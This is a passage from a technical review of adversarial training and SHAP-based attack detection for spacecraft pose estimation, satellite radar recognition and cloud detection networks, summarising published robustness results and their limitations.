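L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the network's output on the clean image, f(x), with the correct answer. The second compares that output with the one for the attacked image, f(x′), and so penalises any change the attack causes. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on stability. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031:

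| 1/λ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Resistance to attack increased greatly as clean accuracy fell by the first few percentage points, but much less as it fell further. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point over the same range.

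The second term does not use the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues note that it can therefore use unlabelled images. This could be useful for spacecraft, because real images of a target in orbit rarely come with a precisely known pose.

### When the output is a pose

Almost any perturbation shifts a pose estimate at least slightly, whereas a class label either changes or stays the same. Adversarial training can therefore only reduce the error in a pose estimate, and engineers have to decide how much error the mission can tolerate.

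The inner attack maximises a single number. For a network like the one Wang and colleagues attacked, the natural choice is the network's own training loss, which weights the position error Lp by exp(−2σp) and the orientation error Lr by exp(−2σr). The remaining term, 2(σp + σr), does not depend on the image, so only the two weighted errors contribute to the attacker's gradient.

Those weights settle the exchange rate between metres and degrees. Training adjusts σp until the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero:

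−2·exp(−2σp)·Lp + 2 = 0, so exp(−2σp) = 1/Lp

Here Lp is the average over the training images, and the same calculation gives 1/Lr for orientation, so the loss measures each error relative to its own average. If the averages were the network's test errors of 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees, an error of one metre would count as much as an error of about 1.4 degrees.

Adversarial training computes the averages from attacked images, so if the attack increases the position error more than the orientation error, position loses weight and the next attacks concentrate more on orientation. A team that cares mainly about reaching the docking point could avoid this by setting fixed weights based on the mission's tolerances, or by attacking Lp alone.

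Networks that find known points on the target need no exchange rate between metres and degrees in their loss. *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations using Adaptive Kalman Filtering* (Park and D'Amico, 2023) uses a network that produces 11 heatmaps, each showing where one point probably lies in the image. Its loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and correct heatmaps. An inner attack could maximise this loss directly, but the heatmaps with the largest loss may not give the worst pose, because the geometric step that follows may discard scattered errors.

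The attack treats each image separately, whichever loss it uses. But a vehicle misses its target because of a series of errors, and a small error that is always in the same direction may do more harm than a large one that changes direction.

### Computation and single-step training

Almost all the extra computation comes from the inner attack. Each inner step needs one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. With seven inner steps and one weight update, each batch takes eight pairs of passes instead of one. SPEED+, the dataset on which Park and D'Amico trained their network, has 60,000 synthetic images, so going through it once would take 480,000 pairs of passes instead of 60,000.

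Adversarial training takes place on the ground before launch, so in orbit the hardened network needs the same amount of computation as an ordinary network of the same size. A network that keeps learning in flight, as Park and D'Amico propose, would be an exception. It would probably have to train on attacked images on board too, because ordinary updates might otherwise gradually undo the hardening.

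Replacing the seven steps with one FGSM step reduces the computation to two passes per batch. Researchers had long dismissed this as ineffective, but *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that it can work if the attack starts from a random point within ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the paper's single-step network reached 46% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step training with the same other speed-ups reached 51% in 69 minutes.

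When Wong and colleagues started the attack from the clean image, or raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.00%, while clean accuracy stayed above 85%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that the failure returns at larger ε even with a random start. According to that paper, the random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbations smaller on average, and a single gradient step is more accurate over a short distance.

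The failure is dangerous because the training log looks normal. In one collapse described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training set. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. In a rerun with more frequent checks, the drop took 75 batches, and clean accuracy rose during it. The network had changed so that the FGSM direction no longer led to harmful images, although harmful images remained within ε. Testing with a three-step attack did not reveal the collapse either, as accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

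To prevent the collapse, Pan keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops on held-out images. This worked in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs failed without it. But it needs a training method that Pan designed for the purpose, and it did not fix plain FGSM training.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared over twenty training methods on the same network and data, testing them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under attack after 2,600 to 2,900 seconds of training. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% after about 7,000 seconds. One single-step method averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs.

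Saving about an hour is a poor reason to accept that risk for a small network that a team trains once and then flies for years. The time saved is greater for pose images, which are larger than CIFAR-10 photographs, but the team would still need to check the finished network with a multi-step attack.

### Larger networks and unfamiliar attacks

Size helps a network resist attacks. When Mądry and colleagues applied PGD training to very small networks, some gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply the method to radar images in *ARMOR* and also note that it often needs wider or deeper networks. Hardening can therefore add to the computation in orbit if the team needs a bigger network to make it work.

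Scaling up adversarial training improves robustness, but the gains appear to level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also mislead people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, achieved with larger networks and better synthetic training images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.3%.

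Research on text classifiers is more encouraging for large models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training needed to reduce an attack's success rate below 10%. The share fell from about 0.3% of the computation used for the model's original training in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest. Spacecraft designers can make little use of this, because limited power and memory lead them to favour small networks.

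Resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to another, even when only ε changes. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), networks trained for one value of ε lose much of their performance when the attack uses a different one. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, a smaller ε than in training was usually harmless, but their digit classifier failed abruptly soon after ε passed the training value.

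Adversarial training protects less well against attacks that differ more from those used in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained image classifiers on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers' resistance carried over to patterns with new shapes but not to those with new colours. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware detectors against PGD and against an attack that rewrites the program itself. Training on either attack did not reliably protect against the other.

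On this evidence, a cloud detector trained against PGD at ε = 8/255 might still fail on a scene with a painted pattern, which changes a few pixels by far more than ε. To train against such patterns, the team would have to think of them before launch and include them in the inner attack.

Some choices of starting network and training objective make unanticipated attacks less likely to succeed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting an existing image classifier with adversarial training at ε = 4/255, and tests them on other kinds of perturbation, including noise and blur. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, and TRADES beat the standard objective overall. When training was limited, the best starting point was a network that had already been adversarially trained. The comparison includes networks of 5 to 10 million parameters,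 about the size of Park and D'Amico's pose network, but all its tasks are classification.

### Adversarial domain adaptation

In spacecraft pose estimation, "adversarial training" also refers to a method with a different purpose. Stanford's Space Rendezvous Laboratory and ESA organised the 2021 Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge, in which teams had labelled synthetic images of the Tango satellite and unlabelled photographs of a mock-up under laboratory lights. Park and D'Amico report that the winners used adversarial training to close the domain gap between the two sets of images.

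In its usual form, this method adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to classify images as synthetic or real from the pose network's internal features. The pose network is trained to make that classification impossible, which pushes it towards features that both kinds of image share. The method does not perturb pixels to increase the pose error and has no ε, so a high place in the competition is no evidence that a network can withstand FGSM or PGD.

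Adversarial domain adaptation also needs images from the environment where the network will be used. Park and D'Amico consider this unrealistic for most missions, because real images of the target become available only during the rendezvous, when the spacecraft has little spare computing power for training.

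## Evidence for adversarial training on space tasks

Researchers have measured adversarial training in detail on radar images of a kind that a satellite could analyse on board, but published figures for spacecraft navigation are very hard to find.

### Radar target recognition

In ARMOR, published in March 2026, Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained networks to recognise vehicles and ships in synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR combines echoes from many antenna positions into one image and works in darkness and bad weather. The images are noisy and low in contrast, and the team says this makes SAR classifiers more sensitive to perturbations than classifiers of optical images. The team intended the processing to run both on board platforms such as small satellites and in data centres.

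The experiments used two public datasets of 128 × 128-pixel images. MSTAR has ten classes of ground vehicle, with 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. The team took five classes of ship from FUSAR-Ship, a collection of images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, giving 500 training and 4,006 test images.

The team adversarially trained three convolutional networks on each dataset with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, then tested them with twenty-step PGD at the same ε. The networks were AlexNet, an older design for ordinary photographs, and Attn-CNN and Two-Stream, which are far smaller and designed for radar images. The table shows the results before and after the team compressed each network.

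| Data | Network | Size in MB | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.54 | 97.6% → 97.5% | 75.7% → 73.8% |
| MSTAR | AlexNet | 228 → 12.5 | 92.3% → 92.4% | 75.4% → 73.1% |
| MSTAR | Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.18 | 94.8% → 94.1% | 83.8% → 82.5% |
| FUSAR-Ship | Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 52.8% | 42.4% → 40.7% |
| FUSAR-Ship | AlexNet | 228 → 17.9 | 45.0% → 44.6% | 39.0% → 39.0% |
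| FUSAR-Ship | Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.24 | 52.1% → 51.4% | 41.8% → 41.3% |

On MSTAR, the attack lowered the uncompressed networks' accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Attn-CNN was the most accurate on clean images, but Two-Stream was 8 points more accurate under attack, so a team that chose by clean accuracy alone would have picked a less robust network. Two-Stream was also the smallest of the three, so design evidently mattered more than size here, although larger networks often gain more from adversarial training.

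The networks did much worse on the ship images, labelling only about half of them correctly even without an attack. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset, in which some classes are far more common than others. This imbalance also makes the figures under attack hard to interpret, because a network can score well above the 20% expected from random guessing by favouring the most common class.

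ARMOR adversarially trained every network it tested. Without an ordinary network for comparison, its results cannot show how much this training reduced clean accuracy, or how much of the accuracy under attack is due to it. Twenty-step PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than reported. The attack changes pixels in the finished radar image, which requires access to the data inside the satellite. An attacker on the ground would instead have to place radar-reflecting objects near the target, which ARMOR does not test.

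### Compressing a hardened network

The main contribution of ARMOR is a way to shrink a hardened network without losing much of its resistance. It starts by pruning, which removes whole channels. A channel is the set of outputs that one filter in a layer produces. The program gives each remaining channel a priority:

priority = predicted hardware saving / saliency

A mathematical model of the chip predicts how much computation, memory or latency (the time needed to process one image) removing a channel would save. Saliency measures how much the network relies on the channel. The saliency measure that usually worked best is the absolute value of the average of (∂L/∂z)·z, where z is the channel's output and ∂L/∂z is the slope of the loss with respect to it. This product estimates how much the loss would change if the channel's output fell to zero. The program therefore removes channels that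 use a lot of resources but contribute little. At the same latency, networks pruned this way almost always resisted attack better than networks pruned by saliency alone.

After each removal, the program attacks the network with twenty-step PGD on a small set of images. It stops once accuracy under attack has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. The networks saved along the way then receive ten more epochs of adversarial training. Finally, quantisation reduces most of their weights from 32 bits to 8.

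For Attn-CNN on MSTAR, pruning cut the number of multiplications by 79% and lowered accuracy under attack by 1.7 points. Quantisation lowered that accuracy by another 0.3 points. Across all six combinations in the table, compression lowered accuracy under attack by at most 2.3 points.

AlexNet on MSTAR had the largest reduction in size, 18-fold, but it was so large that its compressed version is still six times the size of the uncompressed Attn-CNN. A satellite team would probably start with a small network, so the roughly fourfold and sixfold reductions for the two radar networks are a better guide to what it could expect.

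More aggressive pruning reduced accuracy under attack further. In a version of Attn-CNN pruned for the lowest latency, it fell from 75.7% to 70.8%. The drop slightly exceeded the 5% tolerance, which is possible because the program checks the tolerance during pruning, on a small set of images, and not after quantisation. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.4 points, so a test on clean images would have missed most of the damage. Engineers who compress a hardened network need to test the final version under attack again before they load it.

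Another version of Attn-CNN pruned for latency reached 77.6% under attack, better than the unpruned network. Small differences between the compressed versions may be due to chance, since the study reports each result as a single figure, without a spread over repeated runs.

The team ran the compressed networks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. A large data-centre FPGA needed 0.2 to 0.6 milliseconds and 5 to 15 millijoules per image. It was up to 68 times as fast as a server processor running the uncompressed networks. Compared with a graphics processor running the same compressed networks, it ranged from slightly slower to 2.4 times as fast.

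A smaller FPGA, the ZCU104, is more relevant to satellites. It has as much on-chip memory as the Kintex XQRKU60, a space-grade chip, but about 30% fewer logic cells and 37% fewer arithmetic units. Pruning for latency cut the ZCU104's time per image from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds for Attn-CNN and from 2.6 to 0.5 milliseconds for AlexNet. Since these networks fit on the ZCU104, they should also fit on the space-grade chip, although the team did not run them on it or test them under radiation.

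Wickramasinghe and colleagues write that earlier researchers hardening radar classifiers concentrated on network designs and training methods and gave little attention to efficiency. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust work with optical images and try to detect attacks instead of hardening the network against them. Their network marks the pixels that belong to ships in satellite photographs. In one of their examples, an FGSM attack at ε = 0.02 made it miss a ship it had previously marked correctly.

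Bouhlal and Brust, who work at the German Aerospace Center, were thinking more of drones than of satellites. They argue that traditional defences are harder to use on devices with little memory and computing power. This is a good reason to avoid defences that add computation for every image, but a weaker reason to avoid adversarial training, which adds computation after deployment only if it requires a larger network. Results from the compressed radar networks suggest that it doesn't.

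### More spectral bands for the cloud detector

Du and colleagues tried to protect their copy of the Φ-sat-1 cloud detector without adversarial training. They doubled its size in one version by widening the layers, and in another by adding two convolutional layers. In a third version, they gave the network all 13 of the satellite's spectral bands instead of three. They then attacked each version with a new painted pattern designed for it. Without a pattern, all versions labelled every clear test scene correctly.

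| Detector | Accuracy on clear scenes with the pattern | Average confidence in cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 bands | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Two more layers, 3 bands | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Wider layers, 3 bands | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 13 bands | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The larger networks probably failed because they received no new information. If a painted surface looks like cloud in three bands, a larger network given only those bands has little basis for telling the surface from cloud. Ten more bands provide more evidence, and Du and colleagues suggest that an attacker would find it harder to mislead the network in all 13 at once.

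The limits of real paint may explain much of this difficulty. A paint reflects a fixed share of the light in each band, so an attacker who picks a mixture for its effect in three bands has to accept whatever it reflects in the other ten. Mixing only averages the paints, so no mixture can be brighter in a band than its brightest paint.

Paint has almost no effect in Sentinel-2's band near 1,375 nanometres, which is used to detect thin, high cloud. Water vapour absorbs nearly all the sunlight at this wavelength before it can reach the ground and return, so high cloud looks bright and the ground looks dark whatever its colour. The simulation probably captured some of this effect, because the team multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight at ground level, which contains very little light at this wavelength.

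The experiments do not show whether the limits of real paints fully explain the 13-band detector's resistance to the attack. With three bands, restricting the pattern to real paints weakened the attack only modestly. Du and colleagues did not test the unrestricted pattern on the 13-band detector. If that pattern had worked, the protection would come from the limits of paint and would not stop an attacker who can change the image in the satellite's memory.

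There is reason to expect that outcome, because each additional input to a linear model gives the attacker another small shift to add to the total. With 13 bands instead of three, and weights of the same average size, a perturbation of the same ε would move the output more than four times as far. Du and colleagues also cite earlier research in which digital attacks on colour images carried over to multispectral ones. The 13-band detector is therefore promising against attacks made with paint, but its resistance to digital attacks by an insider is unproven.

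The search may also have missed an effective painted pattern. The 13-band detector correctly labelled 94% of the 2,000 scenes that the team used to design the pattern. The search therefore failed to find a pattern that worked even on those scenes, rather than finding one that worked on them but not on new ones.

Du and colleagues report that the detectors modified to use extra bands were slightly less accurate at ordinary cloud detection. Using only three bands had also helped keep the original network under 5 megabytes, small enough for the computer on Φ-sat-1. The team sees the result as a reason to put more powerful computers on satellites.

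*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) develops a similar idea for ships. It proposes combining several sources of input, and argues that this overcomes limitations of single defences such as adversarial training. The benefit depends on how many sources the attacker can reach. A person who paints a roof cannot change a radar echo at will, but malware on a spacecraft's software bus might falsify several sensors together.

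### Spacecraft navigation

ESA's original description of the 2022–2024 project on secure spacecraft guidance included an extension to adversarial training. The executive summary ESA published in November 2024 reports no results for this extension.

The summary explains that the team first pursued detection, and all the defences it evaluates are detectors. Its term "adversarial learning" means training a detector on explanations of normal and attacked images, not retraining the navigation network.

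The project's page in ESA's public library repeats most of the original description but omits the sentence about robustness and adversarial training. It lists the executive summary as the only public document. The team may have done unpublished work on hardening.

The university group's papers also concentrate on detection. Wang and Aouf's *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* presents a detector for landing, as Wang and colleagues did for rendezvous. In a university news article by Quadir, Wang says the group is now using robust optimisation theory to strengthen its networks against attack. Adversarial training is a form of robust optimisation, so the new work may include it, but the article gives no results.

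A second project, ESA's *Robust machine learning systems for dependable space applications*, also aimed to detect and reject adversarial examples. The German company e:fs TechHub led the project, whose possible applications included rover guidance, star tracking and collision avoidance. The project reached level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, but its public page gives no figures for how well the methods worked.

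In 2022, Khadka and colleagues compared three attacks on pose estimation and considered defences. They concluded that the model was still vulnerable and that making it robust would take more work. Their abstract does not specify a defence or give an error for a defended network. Their conclusion is a reason not to assume that standard defences will work on pose networks, but it is not a measurement of adversarial training.

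The word "robust" in a title can also mislead, because it does not always mean resistance to attacks. Singh, Chenni and colleagues (2025) use it in *Bridging the Synthetic–Real Gap* to describe pose estimation that copes with the domain gap.

Wang and colleagues' rendezvous simulation would be a good place to test adversarial training. A team could adversarially train the network, repeat the 120 attacked approaches with both FGSM and PGD, and compare the number of misses. It would also need to measure the error on clean images, because the ordinary network's average position error is already about half the tolerance at the end point. If adversarial training doubled this error, the spacecraft could miss its target without any attack.

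The domain gap between synthetic and real images would complicate the test. ESA reports that the project's pose network had an average position error of about 1.43 metres on laboratory images of a mock-up, with no attack. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs more stable for images close to those it was trained on. If the training images are synthetic and the real ones look different, some of the resistance measured in simulation may disappear in orbit.

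### Training on noise, blur and harsh lighting

Teams that build pose networks often train them on images with added noise, blur or difficult lighting. Adversarial training also pairs altered images with the correct answers, but training on random alterations does much less to prepare a network for attacks.

The linear distance model from the discussion of FGSM, with its 129,600 pixels and weights of 0.001 metres, shows why. Suppose that training adds independent random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of σ. This increases the average squared error of the estimate by σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For σ = 0.01, the increase is:

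0.01² × 129,600 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000013 m²

FGSM at ε = 0.01 shifts the estimate by 1.3 metres, which adds about 1.7 m² to the squared error of an otherwise correct estimate. This is 129,600 times as much as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds on average. Training on the noisy images therefore does little to change the weights that the attacker exploits. The noise would need a standard deviation of 3.6 to add as much error as FGSM, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

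Blur may help more, because it removes fine detail and so trains a network to rely on larger shapes. This would make the network less sensitive to an FGSM perturbation, which often varies from one pixel to the next. But an attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient of the blur-trained network and find a coarser pattern that still causes errors. Varied lighting trains the network to tolerate changes in brightness and shadow that follow the shape of the target. These changes are also very different from a pattern computed from the weights.

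The rendezvous results fit this reasoning because Wang and colleagues had trained their pose network on such images, yet FGSM still caused misses. The network might have missed more often without that training. Measuring the benefit would require a second network, trained only on unaltered images and attacked in the same way.

Differences in terminology can make the protection look stronger than it is. Bouhlal and Brust class random noise, blur and inverted brightness as black-box attacks because they require no knowledge of the network, but none of these methods searches for an input that causes an error. Tests with them can show that a network tolerates poor images, but not that it resists a black-box attacker who works from a copy of the network.

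## Turning explanations into an attack detector

Most published defences for spacecraft navigation networks are designed to detect attacks by examining explanations of the network's output. A pose network normally estimates distance from features such as the target's apparent size and edges. If an attack changes the estimate while the target stays the same, it must have changed the features that the estimate depends on. An explanation that lists each feature's contribution should then look unusual.

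In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) tried using explanations to detect attacks on image classifiers. They distinguish robust features, such as the wheels of a car, from non-robust ones, the faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. An attack works mainly through the non-robust features, so these should contribute more than usual to the output. In one example, an attack made a classifier label a car as a cat. The explanations for ordinary cars had five distinctive rows. The explanation for the attacked image kept two of them and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. This fits the theory, although they describe their reading of the example as speculation.

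### Shapley values

The spacecraft detectors use explanations called SHAP values. These build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member contributes.

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and f is its output when only the features in brackets are available. Let f(none) = 0, f(A) = 4, f(B) = 2 and f(A,B) = 10. A's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after B, so the Shapley value averages the contribution over both orders.

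| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The shares of 6 and 4 add up to the full output of 10. Separately, the two features would produce 4 + 2 = 6. The other 4 comes from their combination, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

For any number of features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

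F is the set of all features, and S ranges over every subset of F that leaves out i, including the empty set. The vertical bars give the number of features in a set. The last bracket is the change from adding i to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half.

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature. For a model with 1,000 features, the formula would need more than 10³⁰⁰ sets, so any practical method has to approximate.

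### SHAP and DeepSHAP

A trained network needs a number for every input. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, therefore replaces missing features with values from a set of ordinary inputs, called background samples, and averages the resulting outputs. When every feature is missing, the result is the network's average output over the background samples. The SHAP values for an image add up to the difference between the network's output for that image and this average. If a pose network estimates a distance of 30 metres and its average is 35, the SHAP values for distance sum to −5 metres.

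DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It works backwards from the output and, at each non-linear unit, compares the present image with a background sample:

m = Δy / Δx

Here Δx is the difference in the unit's input and Δy the difference in its output. Suppose a unit replaces negative values with zero, and its input is −1 for the background sample and 3 for the present image. The input rises by 4 but the output rises only from 0 to 3, so m = 3/4 = 0.75. A feature responsible for 3 of the 4 points of input increase is then credited with 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 points of the output increase. The other features share the remaining 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 points.

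DeepSHAP multiplies these ratios along each path from a feature to the output, adds up the products, and averages the results over the background samples. A second rule handles units where positive and negative changes partly cancel. The method is approximate because it treats each unit separately instead of trying every combination of features.

SHAP values add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, so an attack that shifts a pose estimate always changes some of them, but so does ordinary movement. If an attack makes the network estimate 30 metres for a target that is 35 metres away, the contributions to distance have the same total as in a clean image that gives an estimate of 30 metres. A detector has to recognise the attack from how that total is divided among the features. This is harder than detecting an attack on a classifier, where each class has its own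 typical explanation.

### From pixels to hidden features

The group at City, University of London first developed its method for drones. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) trained a network to steer a simulated drone around obstacles. The network received five successive depth images, in which each pixel records a distance, along with the direction and distance of the goal. It output a forward speed and a turning rate.

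The team attacked the depth images with a 20-step version of FGSM. Under attacks lasting five time steps, the drone completed 35% of its runs. The paper compares this with 97% without an attack, but in those runs the drone had a safety aid that pushed it away from obstacles, which the team switched off during the attacks. With neither the aid nor an attack, the drone completed 80% of its runs, which is probably the fairer comparison.

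The first detector calculated a SHAP value for every pixel and turned the results into a two-colour image, which a convolutional network then checked for signs of an attack. On clean images, the largest SHAP values tended to lie along the edges of obstacles, and the team expected an attack to shift importance to other pixels. Each time step required 163,840 values for each output, and calculating them took many seconds, which was too slow for the drone.

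For the second detector, Hickling and colleagues split the network at a hidden layer of 48 features, just before the image information joins the direction and distance of the goal. They calculated SHAP values only for these features, and only for the turning rate, because the forward speed hardly varied. The detector was a recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence, and it checked for sudden changes over ten time steps. Calculating the SHAP values now took about a fiftieth of a second, and the detector was also more accurate than the first.

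In the drone experiments, large changes in turning rate occurred in only about 61% of attacked cases, and Hickling and colleagues suspect that this limited the performance of the pixel-based detector. An attack that barely changes the output may also barely change the explanation, making the attack harder to detect. Missing such an attack would probably do little harm unless the errors built up over many images.

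### The rendezvous detector

For rendezvous, Wang and colleagues kept the combination of hidden features and a recurrent network. The table follows one camera image through their system.

| Stage | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Camera image | 744 × 480 pixels in three colours, or 1,071,360 values |
| Convolutional and pooling layers | 1,000 features |
| Output layers | 9 numbers describing the pose |
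| DeepSHAP | A table of 9 × 1,000 SHAP values |
| Recurrent network | A yes/no alarm |

The convolutional network is a modified Darknet-19, a design for recognising objects in photographs. Its last convolutional layer produces 1,000 maps, each showing how strongly a learned pattern appears in different parts of the image. The pooling layer replaces each map with its average, leaving 1,000 features.

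One output layer uses these features to calculate the three position coordinates, and another calculates six numbers for the orientation. The six-number form avoids jumps that can occur with quaternions, the four-number form engineers often use. Reversing all four signs of a quaternion gives the same orientation, so two almost identical views could have very different correct answers, which makes training harder.

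DeepSHAP then calculates how much each pooled feature contributed to each of the nine outputs. Wang and colleagues chose pooled features over pixels to save computation. A table for the pixels would have 9 × 1,071,360 entries, or about 9.6 million per image, compared with 9,000 for the pooled features. Because averaging discards location, the detector can find that a pattern is unusually strong but not where in the image it appears, and engineers cannot view the table as a heat map over the image.

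The detector's recurrent network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the table one row at a time and carries a memory of 100 numbers from row to row, with learned rules for what to keep, add and discard. Three more layers, of 100, 50 and 20 units, process its output. A final unit produces a score between 0 and 1, which the detector converts into a yes or no.

In this detector, the rows are the nine outputs for a single image, whereas in the drone detector they are successive moments. This detector can therefore raise an alarm on the first attacked image, but it cannot use a sudden jump between images as evidence.

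Wang and colleagues chose an LSTM because they expected an attack to disturb several outputs together, creating links between the rows. But the outputs have no natural order, and a network that reads the whole table at once could also learn these links. The study does not compare the two designs.

### What the detector learned from

To train the detector, the team made 15,000 SHAP tables for clean images and 15,000 for attacked images, using 1,000 random images from the pose network's training set as background samples. All the images in this first version were computer-generated.

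The pose network's dataset contained 32,500 images, including 6,500 set aside for testing. The clean samples were these 6,500 images and another 8,500 from the training set. In their 2023 preprint, Wang and colleagues created the attacked samples by applying FGSM to the test images and selecting 3,000 results at each of five values of ε (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01). They used 24,000 of the 30,000 tables to train the detector and 6,000 to test it.

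One weakness of this procedure is that the 15,000 attacked samples come from 6,500 images, so many images appear more than once, at different values of ε. Unless the team kept all versions of an image in either the training set or the test set, some of the detector's test samples show the same views as its training samples. The test may then overstate how well the detector would work on new views.

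Second, more than half of the clean samples came from the pose network's training images, but none of the attacked samples did. Networks can respond differently to images they have trained on, so the detector might have learned some of that difference instead of the effect of the attack. When the team retrained the system for laboratory tests, it avoided this problem by making the attacked samples from the same images as the clean ones. The detector again trained only on computer-generated images, and the team used photographs of the mock-up only for testing.

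The only attack in the rendezvous detector's training data was FGSM, so the detector may have learned features specific to FGSM, such as a change of the same size in almost every pixel. Fidel and colleagues trained their detector on a range of attacks and varied the settings of each, so that it would learn what the attacks have in common.

The samples also had only two labels, clean and attacked. One aim of ESA's project was to distinguish attacks from innocent shifts in the input, such as unfamiliar lighting. The rendezvous detector had no training examples labelled as innocent shifts, so it could not learn this distinction directly.

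### The landing detectors

Wang and Aouf adapted the design for their simulated Mars landing. At each step, the landing network receives the current and previous camera images, both in colour and 24 × 24 pixels in size. It reduces them to 16 features, and further layers use these to calculate the engine force in three directions. The SHAP table therefore has 48 entries, in three rows of 16, and the detector's LSTM reads the rows one at a time.

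Wang and Aouf again chose hidden features because SHAP values for pixels would take too much computation. That argument is weaker for the lander, because its two small images contain only 3,456 values. A SHAP table for the pixels would have 10,368 entries, not many more than the 9,000 in the rendezvous table, although DeepSHAP would also have to work back through more layers. Using pixels might therefore be realistic.

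The dataset contained 30,000 clean and 30,000 attacked samples. The team used 48,000 for training and 12,000 for testing, and DeepSHAP used 1,000 background samples. They divided the attacked samples equally among ε = 1/255, 5/255, 10/255, 15/255 and 20/255. Wang and Aouf also measured the lander's success rate at each level, which ESA's project summary leaves out. They ran 30 landings per level, with each attack lasting 30 time steps or until touchdown.

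| ε | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 30 of 30 |
| 5/255 | 12 of 30 |
| 10/255 | 6 of 30 |
| 15/255 | 1 of 30 |
| 20/255 | 0 of 30 |

Landings began to fail at a perturbation between one and five grey levels, much smaller than most of those that made the rendezvous simulation miss its target. The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the lander clearly tolerates little perturbation. A fifth of the attacked samples in the dataset came from ε = 1/255, where every landing succeeded, so the detector also learned to flag attacks that would not have prevented a safe touchdown.

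The lander uses three networks in turn as it descends, but Wang and Aouf describe only one detector. If each network has its own 16 features, the fifth feature in one may respond to a different pattern from the fifth in another. The detector would then have to learn three kinds of normal table without any input identifying which network was in control.

In its project summary, ESA also reports a second landing detector, based on a Transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of its input directly with one another instead of reading them in sequence. The team trained it on the same kind of SHAP values, and it did slightly better than the LSTM in flight simulations. The summary does not describe the Transformer detector's size or structure.

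### What SHAP adds to the activations

Wang and colleagues use SHAP values to reveal changes in how the pose network reaches its answer. A short calculation not in their paper suggests that these values are only a rescaled copy of the pooled features.

Write aⱼ for the activation of pooled feature j, meaning its value for the present image. If the output layer is linear, each pose output k is a weighted sum:

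yₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ·aⱼ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight that connects feature j to output k, and bₖ is a constant. When feature j is missing, SHAP in effect replaces it with its average over the background samples, āⱼ. Adding the feature changes the output by wₖⱼ·(aⱼ − āⱼ), whichever other features are already present. Every order gives the same answer, so no averaging over orders is necessary and the SHAP value is:

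φₖⱼ = wₖⱼ·(aⱼ − āⱼ)

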